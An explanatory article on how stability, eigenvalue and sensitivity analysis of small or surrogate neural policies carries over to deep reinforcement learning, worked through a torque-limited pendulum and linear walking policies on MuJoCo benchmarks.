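# Small neural policies as stand-ins for large ones: how far stability, eigenvalue and sensitivity analysis carry over to deep reinforcement learning

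## What is a low-dimensional policy, and what does it stand in for?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers (its weights) or many more, and nobody can tell by looking at them how the agent will behave.

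A low-dimensional policy involves only a few variables. Engineers can analyse it with the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change over time under a fixed rule. They find the states in which the system comes to rest, compute whether a small push away from them dies out or grows, and work out how both results change when one parameter changes. This is much harder for a large network, so researchers sometimes study a surrogate, which is a small policy or a small fitted model that stands in for the network. How far the surrogate's properties carry over to the original depends on the kind of surrogate and on what is "low-dimensional" about it.

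### The closed loop

Suppose a rigid pendulum has a motor at its pivot, and the task is to hold it upright. Two numbers describe the pendulum's state at any moment, $x = (\theta, \omega)$, where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical and $\omega$ is its angular velocity. The state space $X$ is the set of all possible states, which can be drawn as a plane with angle on one axis and angular velocity on the other. The policy $\pi$ uses the state to choose an action, $u = \pi(x)$, which is the motor's torque.

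Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In the notation of control engineering, which Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, also use, the return from a starting state is

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount rate $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. (Most papers on reinforcement learning write $s$ and $a$ for state and action instead of $x$ and $u$.) Nothing in this formula mentions stability. A policy that earns a high return on the pendulum will usually keep it up, but the training algorithm never checks what happens after an unusual push.

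The policy supplies half of what happens next and physics supplies the other half, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. Put the policy into the physics and the action disappears from the equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) = F(x_t).$$

This single rule $F$ is the closed loop. Stability is a property of $F$, not of the policy alone. For example, a network that balances one pendulum may fail to balance a longer one with the same weights.

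### Fixed points, eigenvalues and cycles

Applying $F$ repeatedly from a starting state $x_0$ gives a trajectory, $x_t = F^t(x_0)$. A fixed point is a state that $F$ maps to itself, $x^* = F(x^*)$. For example, the pendulum standing exactly upright and at rest is a fixed point under any policy that applies no torque there. Good and bad policies can both meet this condition, so the pendulum's behavior near the fixed point is more informative.

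Close to a fixed point $x^*$, a small disturbance $\delta$ evolves almost linearly, with $\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial F_i / \partial x_j$ at $x^*$. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a number for which some direction $v$ satisfies $Jv = \lambda v$. Each step multiplies a disturbance along $v$ by $\lambda$, so $t$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^t$. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, all small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1, some disturbances grow. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the Jacobian alone does not determine stability. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the disturbance rotates as it shrinks or grows, as when a pendulum swings back and forth before it settles.

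Many models treat time as continuous and give a rate of change, $\dot{x} = g(x)$. Fixed points are the states where $g(x^*) = 0$. Disturbances behave like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $g$, and stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. This agrees with the discrete-time condition, because sampling a continuous system every $\Delta t$ seconds turns $\lambda$ into $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$, whose absolute value is below 1 exactly when the real part of $\lambda$ is negative.

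The chain rule shows where the policy enters:

$$J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}.$$

A policy affects stability near a fixed point through its slope there, meaning how sharply the action changes as the state changes. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, so that without control any error grows by a fifth at each step, and let the policy be $u = -kx$. The only eigenvalue is then $1.2 - k$. With $k = 0.5$ it is 0.7 and errors shrink, but with $k = 2.5$ it is $-1.3$, so the policy overcorrects and the error changes sign and grows at each step. Sensitivity analysis of a small system computes derivatives such as that of the eigenvalue with respect to $k$, which here is $-1$. For a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, a two-by-two matrix replaces the single number $1.2 - k$.

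Some tasks have no resting state. A walking robot ideally repeats its stride, and this motion is naturally described as a limit cycle, an isolated orbit that returns to its start after a period $T$, so that $x_{t+T} = x_t$. When the cycle is stable, nearby trajectories approach it. Stable fixed points and stable limit cycles are both attractors, sets $A$ for which $\mathrm{dist}(x_t, A) \to 0$ whenever the trajectory starts close enough. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add another type, the strange attractor, a bounded region in which the motion stays irregular.

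They also describe attractors as places the system moves towards "regardless of initial conditions", which is true only within limits. The limits are the basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to $A$:

$$B(A) = \{x_0 : \mathrm{dist}(F^t(x_0), A) \to 0\}.$$

With a weak motor, the basin of the upright pendulum may cover a tilt of only a few degrees, and the pendulum falls from any starting point outside it. The eigenvalues at the upright point do not measure the basin's width. Bounding the basin requires other tools, such as Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every trajectory. Lyapunov exponents extend the idea of an eigenvalue from a single point to a whole trajectory.

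### From control theory to agents

Control engineers developed these methods for machines they had designed themselves. They knew $f$, they chose $k$, and they could place the eigenvalues where they wanted them. Randall Beer, a computer scientist then at Case Western Reserve University, carried the approach over to autonomous agents. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, each with a state of its own and each feeding the other. In symbols, with $h$ for the agent's internal state and $x$ for the environment's:

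$$h_{t+1} = A(h_t, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = E(x_t, h_t).$$

The behaviour is then a trajectory of the agent and environment together, and in general both shape it. Beer described an agent's fit to its environment as a constraint that this joint trajectory has to satisfy (for the pendulum, say, that the angle stays small). He used the framework first to build a walking controller for a simulated legged agent and then to analyse that controller.

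When the agent is small, such an analysis can reach down to single neurons. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses an agent with 14 artificial neurons, which a genetic algorithm, a search by mutation and selection, had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials. It centred each object in its field of view, scanned back and forth across it, and then either homed in or made a large sideways move. Beer first analysed the joint dynamics of agent and environment, then how the two interact, and finally the single neurons. He wanted a case small enough to understand completely, to give arguments about dynamical explanation a concrete example, and did not offer the agent as a serious model of perception.

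The coupled view is now common. Rudd-Jones and Musolesi's group apply it to agents that are still learning, treating the weights as the agent's changing state. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained policies with memory, and treats the restart of a game or maze as a sudden jump in the joint state. But Beer himself has since warned, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to serve as a scientific theory. Almost any program that runs in time fits the definition. The analysis becomes useful when the system has structure simple enough to describe, which is why its dimension matters.

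### Four things called "dimension"

A pendulum's state has two variables, and the state of a pendulum on a moving cart has four. Zolman and colleagues give their cart policy five numbers because they encode the angle as a sine and a cosine. A policy can also receive far fewer numbers than the state contains. In another of their tasks, the policy rotates a cylinder in a flowing fluid to cut its drag. This policy is small and receives only the lift on the cylinder and the lift's rate of change, but the closed loop includes the fluid, which has infinitely many degrees of freedom in theory and thousands in the simulation.

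**Units in the policy's memory.** A plain feedforward network has no memory units. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) calls such a network static because its output, $y = f_\theta(x)$, depends only on the current input. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, updated by $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$, and each hidden unit adds a variable to the closed loop. Beer's agent has 14 neurons, each with its own state, and the two coordinates of the falling object bring the system to 16 equations.

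Beer's network has 70 connections, and the neural policy that Zolman and colleagues trained for the pendulum on a cart has 4,674 parameters, which is still small by current standards. The number of weights does not affect the size of the Jacobian, which has one row for each environment variable and one for each memory unit. A memoryless policy on the cart therefore gives a four-by-four matrix whether it has 55 weights or 55 million, so for eigenvalue analysis, a deep network that balances a pendulum is already a small system. The number of weights does matter for sensitivity analysis, which takes the derivative of the eigenvalues with respect to each weight.

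**The set of states the trained agent visits** may have far fewer dimensions than the full state space. For example, a trajectory that has settled on a limit cycle follows a one-dimensional loop, however many variables describe each point. Li and colleagues found such loops in the hidden states of recurrent policies trained on mazes and simple video games when they projected those states onto the few directions of greatest variation.

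Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved a bound on this last kind of dimension. The states an agent reaches within a short time of a given state concentrate near a surface of at most $2d_a + 1$ dimensions, where $d_a$ is the number of separate controls. The bound does not depend on the number of state variables. To second order in time, each control contributes one direction for its immediate push and another for its follow-on effect, and the system's drift without any control adds one more. For a simulated cheetah with six motorised joints, the bound is 13. For the pendulum, it is 3, which is no restriction because the pendulum has only two state variables.

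The proof assumes deterministic physics, a training algorithm that knows the true long-run value of each action (though its updates to the weights may be noisy), and a two-layer network of unlimited width that stays close to linear in its weights. In trained agents on four simulated robot tasks, where the networks were wide but finite, the estimated dimension was still below the bound. Tiwari and colleagues also tested a linear system with a single control and between three and ten variables. A control signal chosen freely over time can drive that system to any state, a property called reachability, but under the kind of neural policy the theorem covers, the estimated dimension of the attained states stayed at or below 3. The theorem is local, so one set of 13 coordinates may not work everywhere. A surface can be 13-dimensional in every small patch and still curve through many more dimensions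 overall.

### Three kinds of surrogate

One can train a small policy directly on the task, without using the large network. An analyst then learns about the task, including how simple a policy can solve it and what a stable solution looks like. Zolman and colleagues point to earlier work in which purely linear policies competed with deep ones. But two policies can earn the same return through different movements, with different fixed points and safety margins. The small policy's eigenvalues are therefore evidence only about the small policy until someone compares the two.

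Distillation fits a small model to the actions the large policy takes in many recorded states. For the pendulum on a cart, Zolman and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients to their 4,674-parameter network, and the two produced closely similar trajectories from 15 slightly different starts. The same method did badly on the cylinder, where the network reduced drag by 8.7% and the copy by about 3.7%. The network had learned to switch between full rotation in one direction and full rotation in the other, with a very thin band in between, and a cubic polynomial cannot change that sharply. A distilled policy can show how the original's actions vary across the states used in the fit. It is a less certain guide to stability, because the Jacobian depends on the policy's slope at the fixed point, and a copy can match every recorded action closely and still have the wrong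 slope there.

The remaining option is to leave the policy inside the loop and model the loop. One lets the large policy run, records the states it passes through, and fits a simple rule $x_{t+1} \approx G(x_t)$, often after compressing $x$ to a few coordinates. The regression can be the same one that serves for distillation. Zolman and colleagues use sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which writes the unknown function as a sum of a few terms from a list of candidates:

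$$Y = \Theta(X)\,\Xi.$$

Here $\Theta(X)$ holds the candidate terms evaluated on the data and $\Xi$ their coefficients, most of them zero. With the network's actions as $Y$, the fit is a distilled policy. With the next states as $Y$, and only the current states as $X$, it is a model of the closed loop. (With the actions included in $X$ as well, it is a model of the environment, which Zolman and colleagues use to speed up training.)

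A closed-loop model gives direct access to the fixed points, eigenvalues and cycles of the policy and environment together, which are the subject of stability analysis. But because it merges the two, we can't tell from $G$ alone whether the network or the physics is holding the pendulum up, or predict what the same network would do with a longer pendulum. The fit also depends on how well the data cover the state space. After the first round of training on the cart, the environment model of Zolman and colleagues put the upright equilibrium slightly in the wrong place, because the agent had hardly been there yet. This problem is worse for a closed-loop model, since a policy that works well seldom visits the states from which it would fail.

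## How is a small policy analysed by hand?

The pendulum with a motor at its pivot is a standard test task for reinforcement learning. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, part of a free library of such tasks, the agent applies a torque between −2 and 2. At every step it loses points for being away from the top and for moving, and a few for using the motor. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, write out the equation of motion behind the task. For a rod of length $l$ and mass $m$ under gravity $g$, it is

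$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u .$$

The task sets $g = 10$ and $l = m = 1$, so $\ddot\theta = 15\sin\theta + 3u$. The angle $\theta$ is measured in radians from upright and runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The gravity term has a plus sign because gravity pushes the pendulum away from upright.

For the policy, take

$$u = -2\tanh(k_1\theta + k_2\omega),$$

where $\omega = \dot\theta$ is the angular velocity. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1, so the torque never exceeds the motor's limit. This is about the smallest neural policy possible, a single artificial neuron with two weights. The weight $k_1$ sets how hard the motor pushes back against a tilt, and $k_2$ sets how hard it resists motion.

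### Eigenvalues at the top

Written as two first-order equations, the closed loop is

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = 15\sin\theta - 6\tanh(k_1\theta + k_2\omega).$$

The upright position at rest, $(0,0)$, is a fixed point for any choice of weights. Close to it, $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ and $\tanh z \approx z$. Replacing both functions by these straight lines gives the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 15 - 6k_1 & -6k_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

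and its eigenvalues are the solutions of

$$\lambda^2 + 6k_2\lambda + (6k_1 - 15) = 0 .$$

Both solutions have a negative real part exactly when both coefficients are positive, which means $k_1 > 2.5$ and $k_2 > 0$. Near the top, gravity pulls the pendulum away with strength $15\theta$ and the motor pulls it back with strength $6k_1\theta$, so the motor's pull must be stronger. There must also be some resistance to motion, or the pendulum would swing back and forth around the top forever.

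With $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 2/3$, the equation becomes $\lambda^2 + 4\lambda + 3 = 0$, and the eigenvalues are −1 and −3. Both are real and negative, so a small tilt dies away without oscillating. After the first second or so, the eigenvalue −1 dominates, and the tilt shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each second.

The same algebra applies to other pendulums. If the rod has length $l$ and the same mass, the first condition becomes $k_1 > 2.5\,l$. With $k_1 = 3$, the policy balances rods shorter than 1.2 metres but not longer ones.

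In continuous time, $k_2$ has no upper limit, but the simulator works in steps of 0.05 seconds, updating the velocity first and then using the new velocity to update the angle. Repeating the calculation for this update rule gives the same two lower limits and adds an upper limit on $k_2$. With $k_1 = 3$, the pendulum becomes unstable once $k_2$ exceeds about 6.65, because the motor overcorrects within a single step.

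### How the eigenvalues respond to the weights

For two variables one can solve the quadratic again for each new $k_1$. For larger systems there is a formula that gives the effect of any parameter without solving anything again. Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, give the result and a short derivation. Suppose the matrix $J$ depends on a parameter $p$. A right eigenvector $v$ satisfies $Jv = \lambda v$, and a left eigenvector $w$ satisfies $w^*J = \lambda w^*$, where the star means transpose (and complex conjugate, if the entries are complex). Differentiate $Jv = \lambda v$ with respect to $p$:

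$$J'v + Jv' = \lambda' v + \lambda v'.$$

Multiply on the left by $w^*$. Since $w^*J = \lambda w^*$, the two terms containing $v'$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dp} = \frac{w^*\,\dfrac{dJ}{dp}\,v}{w^*v}.$$

The pendulum's slow eigenvalue, $\lambda = -1$, has right eigenvector $v = (1, -1)$ and left eigenvector $w = (3, 1)$. The weight $k_1$ appears only in the bottom-left entry of $J$, whose derivative with respect to $k_1$ is −6. The numerator is $1 \times (-6) \times 1 = -6$ and the denominator is $3 - 1 = 2$, so $d\lambda/dk_1 = -3$. Raising $k_1$ by 0.1 should move the slow eigenvalue from −1 to about −1.3.

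The derivative with respect to $k_2$ is +3, which is less intuitive. More resistance to motion slows the return to the top, because the motor also resists the pendulum on its way back.

Extrapolating from the first derivative at $k_1 = 3$ gives $\lambda \approx -1 - 3(k_1 - 3)$, which reaches zero at $k_1 \approx 2.67$. The true limit is 2.5. The estimate is off because the slope of the exact solution, $\lambda = -2 + \sqrt{19 - 6k_1}$, changes from −3 at $k_1 = 3$ to −1.5 at $k_1 = 2.5$. At the predicted limit of 2.67, the eigenvalue is still about −0.27. The estimate errs on the safe side in this example, but it could err the other way in a system where the curve bends differently.

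The forecast fails differently when $k_1$ goes up. The two eigenvalues meet at −2 when $k_1 \approx 3.17$. Above that value they are complex and their real part stays at −2, so a stronger push makes the pendulum oscillate but brings it back no faster. The formula fails at the meeting point, where $w^*v = 0$ and the derivative is infinite. Greenbaum and colleagues explain that the formula holds for a simple eigenvalue, one that does not coincide with another, and generally fails for repeated ones.

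Parameters can also move the fixed point. If $g(x, p)$ is the right-hand side of the equations, differentiating $g(x^*, p) = 0$ gives

$$\frac{dx^*}{dp} = -J^{-1}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial p}.$$

Suppose the angle sensor reads too high by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The formula gives $d\theta^*/d\varepsilon = -6$, so an error of one degree should shift the resting position by six degrees. Solving the full equation gives a shift of 7.1 degrees. The policy is this sensitive because the motor's pull near the top ($18\theta$) is only a little stronger than gravity's ($15\theta$). Once the sensor error passes about 1.12 degrees, the stable resting position disappears and the pendulum falls, which can't be predicted from the derivative.

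All these derivatives describe the effects of small changes in one parameter at a time. Variance-based indices let all the inputs vary over wide ranges and divide the variation in an output among them, which takes more computation.

### Beyond the top

The pendulum can also rest away from the top. With $\omega = 0$ and $k_1 = 3$, it has five resting positions, the angles where gravity and the motor balance, $15\sin\theta = 6\tanh 3\theta$.

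| Angle from the top | Eigenvalues | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 and −3 | returns to the top |
| ±15.7° | 1.33 and −3.50 | moves away, towards the top or the bottom |
| ±156.4° | about −0.0000006 ± 3.71i | swings almost without damping |

The unstable equilibria at about 16° arise because tanh flattens out. Gravity keeps growing with the tilt while the motor approaches its maximum, and beyond this angle gravity wins. (The resting position shifted by a faulty sensor disappears when it merges with one of these two.)

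For this policy, it is possible to prove how wide the basin is for a pendulum released at rest. Define

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + 15\cos\theta + 2\ln\cosh 3\theta .$$

Differentiating along a trajectory gives

$$\dot E = -6\,\omega\left[\tanh\!\left(3\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}\omega\right) - \tanh 3\theta\right].$$

The bracket always has the same sign as $\omega$, so $E$ never increases. The sum of the last two terms of $E$ has a shallow minimum at the top of the pendulum's circle, rises to a maximum at ±15.7° and then falls until ±156.4°. A pendulum released at rest between the two maxima cannot leave that range, and one released at rest outside cannot enter it, so the policy succeeds from about 9% of resting angles. Numerical integration shows that an angular velocity of just under 1 radian per second at the very top is enough to carry the pendulum past the maximum.

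At $k_1 = 2.6$ the rim is only 8° from the top, and it moves closer to the top as $k_1$ falls towards 2.5. Raising $k_1$ moves the rim outward, but never beyond 23.6°, the angle at which gravity's torque equals the motor's maximum. The eigenvalues at the top don't reflect this limit, because the motor operates far below its maximum torque there.

At the resting position 156° from the top, tanh is so flat that the motor delivers its full torque and the velocity term $k_2\omega$ has almost no effect. The position is stable by the usual criterion, since its eigenvalues have negative real parts, but they are so close to zero that a small swing would take about 13 days to halve, so motion is hardly damped on any practical time scale. A pendulum released from the very bottom swings between 180° and about 131° and never reaches the top.

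Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics*, his lecture notes at MIT, that a motor adds energy to a pendulum when it pushes in the direction of motion and removes energy when it pushes against the motion. The policy above always pushes towards the top by the shorter route, so it adds energy on the way up and removes that energy on the way down. A weak motor instead has to build up the swing over several passes. Tedrake gives a simple rule for this, which compares the pendulum's energy with the energy it would have at rest at the top. The rule brings the pendulum to the top from almost anywhere but does not hold it there, since a small disturbance can send it all the way round again. The usual solution is to switch to a balancing policy near the top.

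Switching to the balancing policy at the right moment requires knowing its basin. In *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, Gross, Maywald and colleagues estimated this basin for a real pendulum under a linear policy with a hard torque limit. They solved the linearised equations exactly and kept only the starting states from which the predicted torque stays within the limit. The policy failed from some of these states in simulation, so they added a rule-of-thumb bound on the angle. In 100,000 simulated starts for each setting, the policy stabilised the pendulum from every start inside the corrected estimate. The estimate also held in 570 runs on the physical pendulum, with the torque limited to half the maximum that gravity can exert.

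Measuring return would have shown at once that the hand-made policy performs badly from the bottom. In a 200-step episode, it loses less than one point from a resting start at 10° but about 1,500 from the bottom, whereas the deep network that Cyranka and colleagues trained loses 149 on average over random starts. However, average return can also miss failures. Cyranka and colleagues also studied a published policy that consists of one short formula and performs as well as the deep network in the original simulator. Linearising the formula by hand gives eigenvalues of about −4.7 ± 5.0i near the top, so the policy is comfortably stable there. But computer-assisted proofs established that, with shorter time steps, the same formula also has orbits that go round forever.

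### Growth before decay

Even close to a fixed point, eigenvalues describe only the long run. Consider a discrete-time system with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance dies out in the end. But the powers of the matrix are

$$A^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^t & 10\,t\,0.9^{\,t-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^t \end{pmatrix},$$

and the top-right entry rises before it falls. Start with a disturbance of size 1 in the second variable. After one step the first variable is at 10, after nine or ten steps it peaks at 38.7, and only after 63 steps is the disturbance smaller than it was at the start. The second variable feeds the first with a factor of 10 while each loses only a tenth of its value per step, so the first variable accumulates faster than it drains.

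This is transient growth, and it requires a non-normal matrix, meaning $A^{\top}A \neq AA^{\top}$. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the largest possible growth over $t$ steps is exactly $\rho^t$, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius (*Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, 2026). In a strongly non-normal matrix, some eigenvectors are nearly parallel, and a small disturbance can be the difference between two long vectors that almost cancel. As these vectors shrink at different rates, they stop cancelling, and the disturbance grows. The matrix above is the extreme case in which the two eigenvectors have merged into one.

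*Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) brought transient growth to wide attention by studying why smooth fluid flows turn turbulent. Engineers had looked for unstable eigenvalues, but their results often agreed poorly with experiments. Transient growth could explain the mismatch. The linear approximation of a flow, or of a pendulum, holds only while disturbances are small, and a disturbance that first grows 39-fold may become too large for it before the predicted decay begins.

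The pendulum's Jacobian is non-normal, but with the angle in radians and the velocity in radians per second, a small disturbance grows by at most about 4% before it decays.

A single number, the Kreiss constant, summarises how much growth to expect. In the standard definition, which Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, also uses, it is

$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{|z| > 1}\,(|z| - 1)\,\big\|(zI - A)^{-1}\big\|$$

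for discrete time, with $z$ ranging over the complex numbers outside the unit circle. For continuous time, $z$ ranges over the numbers with positive real part, and $\operatorname{Re} z$ replaces $|z| - 1$. The constant equals 1 for a stable normal matrix and can be arbitrarily large otherwise. The Kreiss matrix theorem uses it to bound the peak growth of a system with $n$ variables from both sides:

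$$\mathcal{K}(A) \;\le\; \sup_{t \ge 0}\|A^t\| \;\le\; e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(A).$$

For the example matrix, the largest value occurs near $z = 1.1$ and gives $\mathcal{K} \approx 25$. The theorem then places the peak between 25 and 136, and the actual peak is 38.7.

Mitchell gives an equivalent definition that matters more for surrogates, in which the Kreiss constant measures how far small changes to the matrix can push its eigenvalues outside the unit circle, relative to the size of the change. Replacing the zero in the bottom-left corner of $A$ with 0.004 changes the eigenvalues to 0.7 and 1.1. The larger one exceeds the limit by 0.1, and 0.1 divided by 0.004 is 25, which is again the Kreiss constant. A change of only 0.001 brings an eigenvalue to exactly 1. So if someone had estimated this matrix from recorded data, an error of one ten-thousandth of its largest entry could reverse the conclusion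 about stability. The eigenvalues of a fitted model are reliable only when the Kreiss constant is modest compared with the accuracy of the fit.

The constant can also be a design target. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (Apkarian and Noll, 2019) shows how to choose feedback that makes it significantly smaller in the closed loop. In this example, that means adjusting the policy to limit the temporary growth as well as to ensure the final decay.

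*Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2026) tested how much non-normality matters when a system is subject to constant noise. Wu built matrices with identical eigenvalues and a spectral radius of 0.93, changed only the angles between the eigenvectors, and fed the same noise into each. Both the peak growth and the spread of the states rose steadily as the eigenvectors moved closer together. In simulations of a small flying robot under the strongest noise, local linear models had an average peak growth of about 9. The controlled evidence comes from artificial matrices, so it remains unclear how non-normal trained policies usually are.

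Outside a fixed point there is a further complication. The Jacobian changes from step to step as the state moves, and stable matrices can combine into an unstable sequence. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two matrices can each have only zero eigenvalues, so that applying either one repeatedly removes any disturbance within two steps, yet alternating between them can multiply some disturbances by four every two steps. *SALSA-RL* (Li and Maulik, 2026) computes eigenvalues for deep policies from a matrix that governs how the agent's actions evolve and changes with the current state. It presents the result as a diagnostic of how regular the policy is, with no guarantee that the physical system is safe.

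### Four assumptions

The calculation for the pendulum relied on conditions that a deep policy may not meet.

The hand analysis used known, smooth dynamics, so every entry of the Jacobian came from differentiating a formula. With only a simulator, one can estimate the same derivatives by changing each variable slightly, but this fails where the dynamics have corners or jumps, as when a walking robot's foot hits the ground. Even the pendulum has a jump at the bottom, where the angle switches from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ and the policy switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other.

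The hand analysis used a known fixed point. Because the policy was symmetric, the pendulum had to be able to rest at exactly zero. Training does not guarantee a fixed point there. The formula that Cyranka and colleagues examined contains a constant of 0.27 and holds the pendulum about one degree off the vertical. For a large network, someone has to search for the fixed points numerically, and a search that starts from the states the agent usually visits could easily miss the equilibria at 16° and 156°.

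The pendulum example has only two variables. Computers can find the eigenvalues of matrices with thousands of rows, so this part of the analysis scales well. The Kreiss constant is harder to compute. Even with Mitchell's faster methods, the work grows on average with the fourth power of the number of variables, so ten times as many variables take about 10,000 times as long. Mapping a basin by brute force scales even worse, because a grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the pendulum and $10^{20}$ for a system with ten variables. The energy function that settled the question here came from the particular form of the pendulum's equation, and there is no general method for finding one.

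Finally, it assumed no noise, so the starting state determined everything that followed. Under constant random disturbance, the state never settles, and its spread depends on the whole course of the transient growth. If the second variable of the example matrix receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, the first variable eventually fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 162. If the random pushes on the pendulum can be arbitrarily large, a run of them will eventually carry it over the rim. The average time the policy keeps it up depends on the strength of the noise and the height of the rim, as well as on the eigenvalues at the top.

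## How small can a policy be and still do the task?

The one-neuron policy for the pendulum balances it but never swings it up. If a policy of roughly that size could also walk, steer or play a video game, engineers could analyse it directly, without a surrogate. Several groups have looked for such policies since 2017 and, on some standard tasks, found ones far smaller than the deep networks in common use.

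### Linear policies that walk

Researchers usually test walking policies on simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. A linear policy computes each motor's torque as a weighted sum of the observations, such as joint angles and velocities, plus a constant. In matrix form, this is $u = Mx + b$. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies on six of these tasks with a standard gradient method. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, did the same with a method that needs no gradients through the policy.

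Their method starts with a matrix of zeros. It draws a random matrix $\delta$, runs the body once with $M + \nu\delta$ and once with $M - \nu\delta$, and moves $M$ towards whichever earned more. Over $N$ random directions, the update is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k ,$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a run, $\nu$ sets the size of the random changes, $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in that round. The stronger versions also rescale every observation to a similar range, without which the humanoid did not learn.

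| Task | Weights in $M$ | Linear, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Linear, Mania and colleagues | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 33 | 3,651 | 3,909 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 102 | 4,149 | 6,722 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 102 | 5,234 | 11,389 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 888 | 4,607 | 5,146 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 6,440 | 11,600 | 6,482 |

The last column holds published scores for networks trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), then a leading algorithm. Mania and colleagues' scores overstate typical performance, because each is the best result across many settings and three random seeds. When they repeated the training with 100 seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% succeeded on the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

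A linear policy isn't always small. The humanoid's matrix has more entries than the 4,674-parameter network that balanced a pendulum on a cart. Its advantage for analysis is that its slope is $M$ everywhere, as long as the motors stay within their limits. If the policy observes the full state, $M$ takes the place of the policy's slope in the closed loop's Jacobian, and the formula for eigenvalue sensitivity becomes

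$$\frac{d\lambda}{dM_{ij}} = \frac{(w^*b_i)\,v_j}{w^*v},$$

where $b_i$ is the column of $\partial f/\partial u$ that belongs to motor $i$. One pair of eigenvectors therefore gives the effect of all 33 of the hopper's weights on an eigenvalue.

This simplifies only the policy. The body still has the same number of state variables, and its feet still hit the ground. The formula is also limited to fixed points, such as standing still, whereas walking is a cycle in which changing one weight has an effect throughout the stride.

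### Are the tasks too easy?

These results may reflect the benchmarks more than they reflect deep policies, and the researchers who obtained them largely agree. Benjamin Recht, who co-invented the random search method, wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues had set the threshold for success at 5,280. Mania and colleagues raised it to 6,000 because standing still earns so many points. Their best score was 11,600, well above what standing still could earn.

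The tasks are also easy in a way that matters more for stability, because each run starts with the body upright and close to its normal gait, and on several tasks it ends when the body falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained this way learned a limit cycle for walking but could not recover from even small pushes. The cycle's basin of attraction was narrow, which could not be inferred from the score.

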